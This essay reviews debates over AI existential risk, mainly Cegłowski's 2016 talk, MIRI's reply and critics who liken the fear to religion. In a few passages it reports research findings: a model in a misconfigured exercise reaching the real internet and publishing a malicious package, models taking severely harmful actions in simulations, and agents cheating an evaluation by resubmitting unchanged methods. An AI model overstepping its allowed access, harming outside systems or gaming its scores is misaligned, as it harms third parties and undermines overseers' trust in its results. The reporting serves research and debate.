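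In 2017 Brooks said that the people who raised the alarm did not know how hard it was to get AI to work in a product. By 2026 that claim had become plainly false, because many of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* do that for a living. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger now has to explain why so many practitioners are mistaken, and the fact that Hawking was a physicist does not explain it.

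The objection to Hawking and Musk as individuals has held up better. Hinton's change of mind in 2023 does not show that either of them knew anything about AI in 2014, and a person can be right without good grounds. Musk's estimate now resembles Hinton's, but the governors he addressed in 2017 would have learned more from the survey that Grace and her colleagues had published two months earlier.

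## The argument that clever people are easily persuaded of AI risk

Maciej Cegłowski argued that clever people, researchers included, fall for the fear of AI because they are clever, so surveys of researchers do not rebut him. He made the argument in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a 45-minute talk on 29 October 2016 at Web Camp Zagreb, a conference in Croatia. Weird Things' *how to tame your superintelligent robot…* (2017) describes him as a web developer and entrepreneur. The objection that Musk was not a practitioner therefore applied equally to Cegłowski, and Yampolskiy later raised that objection. Cegłowski did not claim inside knowledge of the field. He wanted to help people who could not win an argument about superintelligence decide whether to believe in it.

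Boing Boing (2016) recommended Cegłowski's talk that December and agreed that the fear of superintelligence was irrational and had essentially no evidence behind it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, replied in January with *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), which answers 22 points one by one, eleven about the argument for danger and eleven about the people who believe it.

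### The six premises

Cegłowski began with the premises that he thought Bostrom's argument needed.

1. Thinking minds exist, so they are possible.
2. The brain is an ordinary, though very complicated, arrangement of matter, and electronics could in principle imitate it.
3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law sets the limit at human intelligence. Evolution produced the cheetah and had no direct route to the motorcycle, which is faster.
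4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, and could move to better hardware without having to learn everything again.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

Cegłowski illustrated the conclusion with a robot that tells jokes. Its designers improve it until it is funny enough to help with its own design. While they are home for the weekend, it makes itself tens of thousands of times funnier than anyone who ever lived, and by Monday everybody who talks to it dies laughing. He called this a caricature, meant to "vaccinate" his audience against the real argument.

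MIRI praised Cegłowski for laying out Bostrom's case but corrected the sixth premise. Bostrom says that self-improvement would be useful for many goals, not that every intelligent machine will want it. A larger gap is that the six premises lead to a very intelligent machine but don't address what it would want or whether people could stop it, and the danger depends on both. A listener could therefore accept all six and still expect the machine to be harmless, though Cegłowski discussed these questions later in the talk.

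### Objections to the argument itself

Cegłowski said that Hawking was far more intelligent than a cat but could not talk his cat into its carrier if it did not want to go. He deliberately chose a disabled man as his example because an AI on a server, having no body, would also have to persuade others to act for it. It might understand people no better than people understand cats. MIRI replied that a program with an internet connection can trade shares, send email and hire staff, so it could pay somebody to catch the cat. People are also easier to persuade than cats, because they understand language and act on reasons.

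MIRI was right that a program can do a lot without a body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes an exercise that a misconfiguration had connected to the real internet. During the exercise, one of the company's models, Claude Mythos 5, found a free email provider, opened an account with a public library of software and published a malicious package there, which 15 outside systems installed. The incident is weaker evidence on whether a machine could defeat people who knew about it and were trying to stop it.

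Cegłowski also compared the theory with existing AI. He said the successes of 2016 came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, not from programs that rewrote themselves. He described a trained network as opaque, with no way to keep improving it except to train it again on more data. MIRI granted that this might be true but replied that people can start work on a danger without thinking it imminent.

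Cegłowski was right about what drove progress, but he did not consider that AI systems might do the retraining. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report that AI agents searched the literature, proposed training methods, retrained other models and used the scores to decide what to try next. In an early trial, one Claude model did part of another's training. People still chose the aims, the tests and the computing budget, so these agents did far less on their own than the robot in the joke does in a weekend.

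Two more objections concern a machine's motives. Cegłowski thought that a complex mind would probably have complex motives, so a machine that could discuss Shakespeare might well write poems about paperclips instead of turning people into them. He also recalled that the smartest person he had ever met, a roommate, lay around smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. On the first point, MIRI observed that a company can carry out very complicated plans for the simple goal of making money. The example is not decisive, because the people who run companies have other motives and sometimes act on them. MIRI partly accepted the second point. People pursue their goals only within limits, so engineers may be able to build machines that do the same. But a company that did so might lose money to its competitors, and nobody yet knew how to specify a limited ambition precisely, so the possibility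 of such machines is a reason to do safety research.

The objection from childhood has held up better. Cegłowski expected that a young AI would need people to look after it for decades, because children need years of contact with the world before they can do much, and more intelligent animals take longer to grow up. MIRI replied that a machine can learn from many people's experience at once. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years will see 100,000. Britain's National Health Service sees about that many in 3.6 hours, so a year of its records would contain almost 50,000 years of medical experience. This is a good answer where the records already exist, but it doesn't help a machine that needs the result of an experiment nobody has done. Even Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, accepted that learning sometimes means waiting for a slow natural process, and that for a computer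 a one-second test is slow.

Cegłowski doubted that anyone could program a superintelligence with perfect morals at the first attempt. Engineers could not even build a secure webcam, he said, and someone had recently used a design flaw in Ethereum, a system for writing contracts in software, to drain tens of millions of dollars from it. MIRI agreed that nobody should try this, and preferred machines with limited tasks that people could correct. But Cegłowski's objection works against his own conclusion, because if programmers cannot build anything securely, there is more reason to fear powerful AI.

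MIRI ended with five propositions, and said it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it gave up any of them. One was that a machine can grow in power without growing in benevolence. Another was that self-improvement could double a machine's abilities over a time closer to weeks than years. The claim about self-improvement is much more doubtful than the one about benevolence, and Cegłowski's points about data and childhood count against it.

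### The visitors in robes

Everything so far belongs to the inside view, which means judging a claim by its arguments. Cegłowski gave at least as much weight to the outside view, judging a claim by the track record of similar claims and of the people who make them. He asked his audience to imagine strangers in robes and beads at the front door, who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". They answer every question, and after an hour the householder is completely convinced. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the householder's experience suggests that they are a cult.

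Cegłowski knew he was easy to convince. When he lived in rural Vermont, he used to drive home from the airport at night listening to Art Bell, a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a street light, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. Stories about superintelligence gave him the same feeling.

He found a name for the remedy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), an essay by Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who had listed worried AI researchers in 2015. The term means not acting on arguments one cannot refute, in fields where one cannot tell good arguments from bad. Alexander first published the essay on an older blog and later reposted it on Slate Star Codex. When he was young, Alexander had read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history, and thought him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously right too,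 and then the replies to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, who were each convincing but contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

Cegłowski also called the belief a form of religion and described how he thought it affected people. He said they multiplied tiny probabilities by huge numbers of future lives until no other problem seemed worth working on. He compared this to communism, under which people had to put up with shortages until somebody had fixed the world. In his account, believers saw themselves as lone heroes, admired one another for outlandish ideas, and accepted other strange doctrines, such as the idea that everyone lives in a computer simulation.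 He said some began to imitate the machine they feared by manipulating people and collecting power.

### Testing the outside argument

Cegłowski did not set out this argument formally, but it needs something like these premises.

1. On some subjects, a listener finds false arguments about as convincing as true ones.
2. For most people, the danger of superintelligence is one of those subjects.
3. On such a subject, the listener should set the arguments aside and go by outward signs, such as how similar claims have turned out and how the believers behave.
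4. The outward signs of AI risk are bad.
5. So the listener should not act on the warning, even without finding anything wrong with it.

The first premise is sound, and probability theory explains why it matters. After hearing a convincing argument, a listener should multiply the earlier odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

P(convincing argument | claim true) ÷ P(convincing argument | claim false)

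If a listener finds false claims convincing as often as true ones, a convincing argument shouldn't change the odds they give a claim. Suppose that one strange claim in a thousand is true. This listener should still give such a claim one chance in a thousand after hearing a convincing argument for it. A better judge, who finds true claims convincing ten times as often as false ones, should give it about one in a hundred. The policy therefore suits people who judge a subject badly. Alexander applied it only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about, and otherwise trusted his own reason.

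MIRI's main reply to Cegłowski was that argument "screens off" authority, meaning that once people have heard someone's reasons, it hardly matters whether he looked like a crank. That is correct for anyone who can assess the reasons, but it does not help the people Cegłowski was advising, who could not.

There is little evidence for the second premise. Alexander learned that he was gullible when he found several incompatible theories convincing, whereas Cegłowski only reported a feeling. The premise would also undermine Cegłowski's own case, because people who cannot judge arguments about superintelligence cannot judge his eleven objections, or Brooks's, either.

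On the third premise, Cegłowski followed Alexander only halfway. Alexander gave up on his own judgment and then believed the professors. The equivalent for AI was to ask AI researchers, and Müller and Bostrom had already found that the most-cited ones gave an 8 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from human-level machines. No survey of astronomers would produce such a number for the Great Upbeaming. MIRI also thought the surface appearances looked "pretty good", and named ten researchers, including Russell and Hinton. A listener who deferred to the field in 2016 would have believed there was a small chance of a distant disaster, which is far less than some of the enthusiasts believed.

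### Choosing the comparison

The fourth premise depends on which past claims resemble the warning about AI. The warning looks hopeless when compared with prophecies of the end of the world, because all of them have failed. It looks better when compared with scientists' warnings about new technology, some of which were right. MIRI pointed out that many people have believed they could fly, and that nearly all were wrong. Anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because of that record would have lost, and would have needed to learn some engineering to bet correctly.

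The outside view gives no rule for choosing between such comparisons. One sensible test is whether the shared feature has anything to do with being right. The visitors' robes have little to do with it, while their having no way of knowing when a UFO will come matters much more. The people who warned about AI were discussing a machine that well-funded companies were openly trying to build, and anyone could inspect their reasons. They did share one real weakness with the visitors, because in 2016 they had no example of the thing they feared.

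The failure of every past prediction of human extinction is also weaker evidence against new ones than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. A reader of Restricted Data, a blog on the history of nuclear weapons, made a similar point in a comment, saying that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than one would think because only survivors can observe it. This does not excuse prophets who also predicted smaller disasters, which people would have survived to see.

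### Ideas that are strange and true

A rule that rejects all strange claims will also reject the true ones. MIRI imagined the crop scientist Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives. Hardly anyone could ever have truthfully said this, so anyone taking the outside view would have dismissed him as just another megalomaniac. MIRI also imagined a clown who says that two and two make five. A listener can show that his sum implies that zero equals one, but the objection that he is a clown would apply equally if he said that two and two make four.

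In a similar example, Cegłowski himself imagined sending a modern chemistry textbook back to Isaac Newton, who practised alchemy. Newton would read that people can turn base metals into gold, but that the gold gives off deadly invisible rays, and that two handfuls of a newly made metal can blow up a city. It would sound to him like pure mysticism. Cegłowski meant that people today understand the mind about as well as alchemists understood matter. That is a fair reason to distrust confident theories of superintelligence, and an equally good reason not to reject one for sounding mad.

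Alexander admitted this drawback. He thought people without learned helplessness were more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but were also the only ones who could discover that something everybody took for granted was wrong. The policy is therefore safe for most people only if a few others ignore it and check the strange claims. Price's rule, which compares the size of a possible loss with the effort of investigating it, suggests that the claims with the highest stakes should be among those they check. Cegłowski distrusted such calculations. Price granted that the probabilities were rough and disputed, but said the same was true of risk management in general, where people still have to choose and doing nothing is a choice.

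### Whether intelligence makes people easier to persuade

Cegłowski wondered whether very smart people were especially vulnerable to belief in AI risk and also especially good at spreading it. The second suggestion is easy to accept, since clever people will defend any belief well, however they came to hold it. The first is harder to establish, but Alexander's essay offers a possible mechanism. Most people would lose arguments to politicians, dishonest businessmen and smooth-talking partners, so they protect themselves by rejecting any conclusion that sounds weird. A very clever engineer has seldom met an argument too hard for him to judge, so he never learns to do this. If this is right, clever people see through more bad arguments than others do, but are more likely to act on the ones that fool them.

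Neither Alexander nor Cegłowski had much evidence. Alexander remembered hearing of a study that found terrorists were disproportionately well-off and college-educated, many of them engineers, and Cegłowski had anecdotes about Silicon Valley. A proper test would compare how people of different ability respond to the same arguments about AI. In a later survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, AI researchers were about a third as likely as the British public to think that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. This is slight evidence against Cegłowski, but the question covered every kind of risk, not superintelligence in particular. The famous believers are clever, but so are the famous sceptics, and a simpler explanation is that people who write successful books and run large companies usually are.

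Even good evidence that clever people are easily persuaded of AI risk would not show that the risk is unreal. It would support a genetic argument, which judges a belief by how people came to hold it rather than by the evidence for it. MIRI remarked that nobody would set the budget for nuclear security by how impressed they were with Leo Szilard's temperament. Cegłowski made a stronger argument about power. He thought that people who trusted long chains of abstract reasoning were "the wrong people to be running a culture", and someone who believes everything in Bostrom's book could agree.

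### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Cegłowski opened his talk with an earlier scientific worry about the end of the world. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion could ignite the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse if they collide hard enough, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts of energy. If that energy made more nuclei fuse, the fire might spread around the planet. The physicists did the calculation, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead.

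Critics of the talk turned this example against him, because the physicists had taken the inside view and examined the problem itself, rather than reasoning that people who predict the end of the world are usually wrong. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe said that Edward Teller asked a group of about eight physicists at Berkeley in 1942 whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later did a much better calculation. By the day of the test, Bethe was completely certain that the atmosphere would not ignite, and his only fear was that a part he had helped design would fail.

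Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the reasoning in 1946. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they found that heated air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion, so the reaction would die out before it could spread. But they ended less confidently, according to Restricted Data, calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experiments. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory ruled out ignition of both the air and the sea. Even an ocean with twenty times as much heavy hydrogen would need a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite.

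In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize for work on high pressures, warned Bethe that an underwater bomb test might ignite the sea. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, which put him in much the same position as Hawking on AI. He was wrong, but the bomb's makers passed his letter to the general in charge rather than telling him to keep to his own field, and Bethe addressed the question in print that same month.

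Cegłowski had anticipated part of this reply. He said the physicists could trust their answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. Nobody has comparable laws of intelligence, which makes any confident prediction about superintelligence suspect. But it also means that nobody can calculate a margin of safety, which was the justification for going ahead in 1945.

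At the end he returned to the bomb, comparing people who worry about superintelligence to physicists who thought only about igniting the atmosphere and forgot that they were making nuclear weapons. He wanted programmers to think about surveillance and about careless or exploitative uses of machine learning. This is reasonable advice about priorities, but the precedent suggests that people can do both, since a handful of physicists checked whether the atmosphere would ignite while the others worked on the bomb.

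Even a good calculation leaves some doubt. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had approved the test because the odds of disaster were tiny. Horgan gives her figure as slightly less than one in three million and Nautilus as a limit of three in a million, while Bethe said that she had completely misunderstood Compton. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such numbers mislead in any case. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster X only if the argument A behind it is sound. The full probability is

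P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure.

The same formula applies to the outside argument. A person might be 95 per cent sure that Cegłowski is right and there is no danger, but accept the median machine-learning researcher's 2016 estimate of a 5 per cent risk if Cegłowski is wrong. That leaves a risk of 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400, which is far higher than the risk to the species that Price thinks anyone may ignore. The formula also counts against people who are nearly certain of doom, as Yudkowsky later was, because their argument may contain a mistake too.

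### What experiments can now test

Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". MIRI largely conceded the point in 2017, calling the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI "a huge problem". MIRI proposed a mathematical remedy, in which researchers would imagine unlimited computing power so that they could state their ideas simply enough for others to spot a mistake on a whiteboard.

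In June 2026 Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk again. It quoted the remark about experiment, which was fair in 2016, but left out the words "given our current technology", making the remark false as a description of 2026.

Anthropic ran experiments on the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it was attacking was a simulation. Researchers reran the model from chosen points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of trials and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent.

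These results concern one part of the argument for danger, the claim that a capable machine may do harm while pursuing a goal nobody meant to be harmful. They do not show a machine with ambitions of its own, because the models kept to their assigned task and did not hide what they were doing. Anthropic was also cautious about the replication, in which the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

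Chen and colleagues tested whether training can reduce bad behaviour. They chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception and power seeking, which they defined as taking covert or harmful actions for a gratuitous advantage. For each failure, five AI agents spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain a small model. A separate program scored the results, partly on a test that the agents never saw. The best methods reduced all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

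Those methods also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures the humans had made proposals for. The comparison favoured the AI methods, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the winning AI method was the best of about 150. The team caught the agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

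Researchers can now study parts of the subject by experiment, mainly where someone has found a way to measure failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much of the remaining research is vaguer and harder to check. AI systems could produce work there that looks compelling but contains a critical error that neither people nor machines notice. And no test on a small model can settle how a superintelligence would behave. MIRI had compared the problem to designing aircraft, where a full test is expensive and a bad design may kill the pilot. A full test of whether people can control a superintelligence would endanger everyone.

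## The comparison of AI risk with religion

Nobody can safely run that test, so anyone who fears superintelligence has to reason about a machine that does not yet exist. Several critics thought this was closer to faith than to science. Their comparison combines three claims. The first is that the story of superintelligence resembles an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world and what follows it. The second is that people believe the story for religious reasons, perhaps without knowing it. The third is that the story is therefore false. Each claim needs its own evidence, but the critics seldom separated them.

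### The parallels and the people who drew them

In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) responded to news reports about the fears of Hawking and Musk. He said that technically minded people reject traditional religion, look for something more scientific, and then rebuild the old superstitions in new words. In his account, they expect a threshold much like the end of days, followed by an entity that will run the world and that people should hold in "terrified awe". Lanier returned to the theme in March 2016, at a public debate in New York on whether to trust the promise of AI. Baer (2016), a reporter who attended, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t Just Technology* of seeing AI "in a whole new way" afterwards.

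Cegłowski called his version "Religion 2.0". He thought the belief was a clever trick, because it let atheists imagine building a God instead of believing in an existing one. The machine would be all-powerful and all-knowing. It would be benevolent if its programmers had checked their code properly, and the Devil if they had not. As in other religions, everybody had to act immediately, and the believers needed money.

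He also counted four ways in which superintelligence might make people immortal, and asked what other belief system offered as many. Tiny medical machines could keep a body young forever. A brain scan could move a person into a computer, even a dead person whose head had been frozen. A machine could recreate other dead people from records and the memories of those who knew them, or regrow them from their DNA inside a simulation. And if the world is already a simulation, whoever runs it may have kept backups.

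In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (spring 2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi described a "Church of Singularitarians" and counted Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates among its members. He gave it three dogmas: superintelligence will probably arrive in the foreseeable future, it may well dominate humanity, and the present generation must either prevent it or make it benign. He called the faith irrefutable and said its prophets liked dates that were close enough to worry about but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of past predictions supports him on the dates, but experts and non-experts shared this habit, so it was not unique to the people he was mocking.

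Floridi also described the other side as a church. Its members, the "AItheists", hold that computers cannot think and never will, so there is nothing to discuss. He named the philosopher John Searle as one of them and described both churches again in the 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*. A label that fits both people who fear superintelligence and people who think it impossible doesn't show which of them is right.

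Kevin Kelly (2017) meant something different by religion. He listed five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI:

- AI is already getting smarter at an exponential rate.
- People will give it a general-purpose intelligence like their own.
- Silicon can support human intelligence.
- Intelligence can grow without limit.
- A superintelligence could solve most of the world's problems.

He found no evidence for any of them and concluded that the idea was "more akin to a religious belief". He compared its believers to Pacific islanders who saw aircraft deliver goods during the Second World War and formed cults to pray for more.

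A lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt a belief, but it does not make the belief religious. Someone who buys shares on a bad tip also lacks evidence. Kelly's list mixes hopes about AI with fears about it. A machine could be dangerous if it only planned better than the people trying to stop it, even if it did not have unlimited intelligence and could not cure cancer.

The science journalist John Horgan made the comparison in passing in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He said that smart people who believed preposterous things never ceased to astonish him, and gave as examples Yudkowsky and Francis Collins, the geneticist who directed the US National Institutes of Health and who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Horgan did not argue that the two men's beliefs were alike in any way except that he found both preposterous.

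Of these five critics, only Lanier had worked close to machine learning, as chief scientist of a company that Google bought to get into face recognition. Kelly was the founding editor of Wired, according to Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult*, and Cegłowski was a web developer. Anyone who accepted the objection that people who don't work on AI lack the expertise to judge it would have to discount most of what these critics said about AI. The objection is weaker against their comparison with religion, because building AI does not teach anyone to recognise religious beliefs about the end of the world. The relevant specialists are scholars of religion, who had been studying the resemblance for years.

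### How close the resemblance is

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, compared ancient apocalyptic writings, such as the Book of Revelation and the Jewish text 4 Ezra, with popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Kurzweil. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) wrote that early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism had three main elements: people felt alienated in the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies so that they could live in it.

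He found all three in the modern books. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that the body makes people slow to learn and quick to forget, and eventually dies. They expect people to escape by copying their minds into machines. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) adds that both men expect the dead to return as simulations accurate enough to count as the same people. The order of events is also similar. Moravec predicts a comfortable period on Earth, which Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden, before minds leave their bodies behind. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) compares this period with the thousand-year reign of Jesus that comes before the New Jerusalem.

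The first claim is well supported for Moravec and Kurzweil. The similarities are more specific than those a scholar can usually find between two sets of books, and Kurzweil himself called his work a "spiritual quest". But both described a paradise, while the four men of 2014–2017 became famous for describing a disaster.

| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | The warning about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
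| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies are slow and mortal | Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence |
| What brings the end | God's plan, which nobody can change | Technological progress, which they think inevitable | A badly chosen goal, which people might avoid |
| What comes after | A perfect kingdom | A virtual paradise | Perhaps no people at all |
| What believers receive | Glorified bodies and eternal life | New life as software | The same fate as everyone else |

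Like the religious story of the apocalypse, the warning about AI includes a being of immense power, a possible end of the world and an urgent call to act. But it lacks the reward, which is the centre of the story in Geraci's account. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes no exception for people who believed the warning. The religion magazine Arc described the book as the culmination of Yudkowsky's life's work.

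Yudkowsky had also distanced himself from Kurzweil in the interview with Horgan. He did not think things would turn out well by default, and he said it was false to tell people they were on course for wonderful times. He had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had taken on too many incompatible meanings. When Horgan asked whether he might become a superintelligent cyborg, he said he did not want to be a cyborg. He also said literal immortality "seems hard", because living much beyond a few trillion years would require physicists to be wrong about the fate of the universe.

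However, hope and fear were always partly connected. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both belonged to the Extropians, one of the groups that Geraci links to this tradition. Cegłowski quoted a passage in which Bostrom imagines so many happy future lives that one tear of joy for each would fill the oceans every second for an almost endless time. A reader who accepts that picture has much more reason to fear extinction than one who thinks only of the people now alive.

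Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, takes this further by examining Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential catastrophe, which includes humanity never reaching technological maturity, even if nobody dies. By that definition, a million years of contented life with today's technology would count as a catastrophe. Grba is right that this builds a particular hope into the meaning of "risk", and someone who does not share the hope can reject that part of the definition. Rejecting it does not affect the rest of the warning, since human extinction would be a catastrophe whatever one thinks of advanced technology.

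In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) also tries to connect the fear of AI with the hope of paradise. In religious prophecy, terror often comes before paradise. Thelot gives the example of Gog and Magog, the enemies whose arrival leads to messianic redemption in Jewish thought, and treats the fear of superintelligence as a similar trial on the way to a new Eden. This fits people who think the danger is worth accepting for what comes afterwards, but not those who expect nothing to come afterwards.

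Some of the most openly religious language about AI now comes from people who do not fear it. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) examines a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that repeatedly begins sentences with "We believe", as a creed does. Andreessen believes that AI will help people become "fully human". If a religious tone counted against a view of AI, it would count against this optimism at least as much as against the warnings.

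### Whether people believe it for religious reasons

A belief can resemble a religious one without having a religious cause, so to show such a cause, a scholar has to study the people who hold the belief as well as the books they read.

For his book *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of Second Life, an online virtual world. He also visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, and surveyed robot hobbyists through websites such as robots.net. About 30 per cent of the hobbyists had read at least one of the apocalyptic books about AI. At Carnegie Mellon, many people told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. He concluded that robotics research does not depend on these claims, though they influence how the public and governments think about it.

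This evidence shows that the ideas had spread, but gives little indication of why anyone accepted them. People can read a book without believing it, and the hobbyists who answered a survey about such books may have been the ones who liked them.

Geraci thinks Shinto, the traditional Japanese religion, helps to explain why Japanese writers on robots did not produce an apocalyptic literature like the American one. In Shinto, objects as well as living things can have spiritual power, and Shinto priests performed rituals to welcome early industrial robots into factories. His suggestion is reasonable, but Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and two countries are too few to separate the effects.

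If a Christian upbringing were enough to make people fear that new technology would bring an apocalypse, such fears should have been common in the second half of the nineteenth century, when trains, electric light and mass production were changing city life in largely Christian countries. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) reports almost none. The nearest case was the "coal question", a worry about how long coal supplies would last. Unlike later inventions, railways could not plausibly have killed everyone, which suggests that what a technology can do matters at least as much as the religion of the people who fear it.

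Beth Singler, an anthropologist at Cambridge, wrote in the magazine Aeon that the keenest believers in AI are fiercely secular but use strangely religious language (Singler, 2017). She attended a two-day conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome ageing, suffering and death. About 60 people came, most of them young men. When she suggested during their discussions that their search for an ultimate foundation of goodness sounded like talk about God, they firmly denied it.

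She also studied Yudkowsky's forum, LessWrong, by reading it without taking part. In 2010 a member called Roko had argued there that a future superintelligence might torment simulated copies of people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused psychological damage to some readers. Other members noticed that Roko's idea resembled the hell they had learned about in Sunday school. Some also compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they stand to lose so much if God exists and they don't believe.

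Geraci and Robinson summarise Singler's main conclusion as that anxiety underlies both the hopes and the fears about AI, which is different from saying that religion does. Her method is good at showing how people talk and what upsets them, but it cannot show what they would have believed if they had grown up without religion. Roko's idea was also an extreme case, so it does little to explain why Russell or Hawking was worried.

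The forum's 2016 survey suggests a way to test the second claim. About 84 per cent of respondents had no religious beliefs, but only 30 per cent came from families without any. If members from religious families were much more afraid of AI than the others, that would be good evidence for the claim. Neither Geraci nor Singler made this comparison, so although the claim is plausible for some people, it remains unproved for the group as a whole.

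### Who gains from the belief

Lanier was more interested in who profited from belief than in believers' motives. He argued that priests had often used the supposed needs of a god to take wealth from everyone else, and that talk of AI as a new kind of being had the same effect. His example was automatic translation. For decades researchers tried to write a neat set of rules for translating one language into another, and failed. In the 1990s they succeeded by matching new sentences against huge collections of human translations. Languages change, so the programs need fresh examples every day from millions of translators, who receive nothing for them. A customer who thinks that an intelligent machine did the work forgets that these people exist. Lanier compared this to telling labourers that a pyramid was for a god when it served an elite.

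This is a strong argument about wages, and it does not depend on whether superintelligence is possible, since a company could exploit its translators and also build something dangerous.

Lanier also made an argument about the danger itself. He imagined a cheap drone that could find and kill a person, and that anyone with a 3D printer could make. Lanier said it hardly matters whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI send out swarms of these drones, because society has to stop them in any case. He thought fear of AI was a way to avoid this difficult political problem.

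Lanier was right that controlling dangerous devices would help against both people and machines. But this works only if the authorities know which devices to control. Bostrom and the others feared a machine that would plan better than the authorities and might use something nobody had thought to guard. Lanier answered that no program was good enough to run the drones, which was a fair description of the programs of 2014.

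Grba applies the charge of self-interest to the study of existential risk. He argues that institutes that receive money from the technology industry spread the idea that AI will soon be enormously powerful, which helps companies sell it. He also complains that these scholars prefer speculating about AI to studying well-documented dangers. The first point is a good reason to ask who pays for research, but it explains some warnings better than others. It is a weaker explanation for *Pacing the Frontier*, because the employees who signed it wanted ways to slow their own employers' work.

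### Whether a religious origin would make the warning false

Even if the first two claims were entirely true, the third would not follow, because it would rest on a genetic argument, in which a belief is judged by its origin and the evidence is left out.

Warnings of nuclear war resemble religion in much the same way. They describe a sudden end of the world by fire, a short time in which to prevent it, experts who understand the danger better than the public, and organisations that need donations. As Geraci and Robinson note, people now use the word "apocalypse" for nuclear war and ecological disaster as readily as for an act of God. Some people surely feared the bomb more because of the Book of Revelation than because of physics, but the missiles were real. In 1942, physicists feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. That fear resembled religion too, and calculation showed it to be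 mistaken. Since the resemblance was present for both a real danger and an imaginary one, it could not be used to distinguish them.

Anybody who sincerely warned of human extinction would predict an end, ask people to act and probably ask for money, whether the warning was right or wrong, so those parts of Cegłowski's list are almost worthless as evidence. The four kinds of immortality are different, because someone can warn of extinction without them. A reader could reasonably become suspicious of an argument for the danger that depended on assuming machines will also raise the dead.

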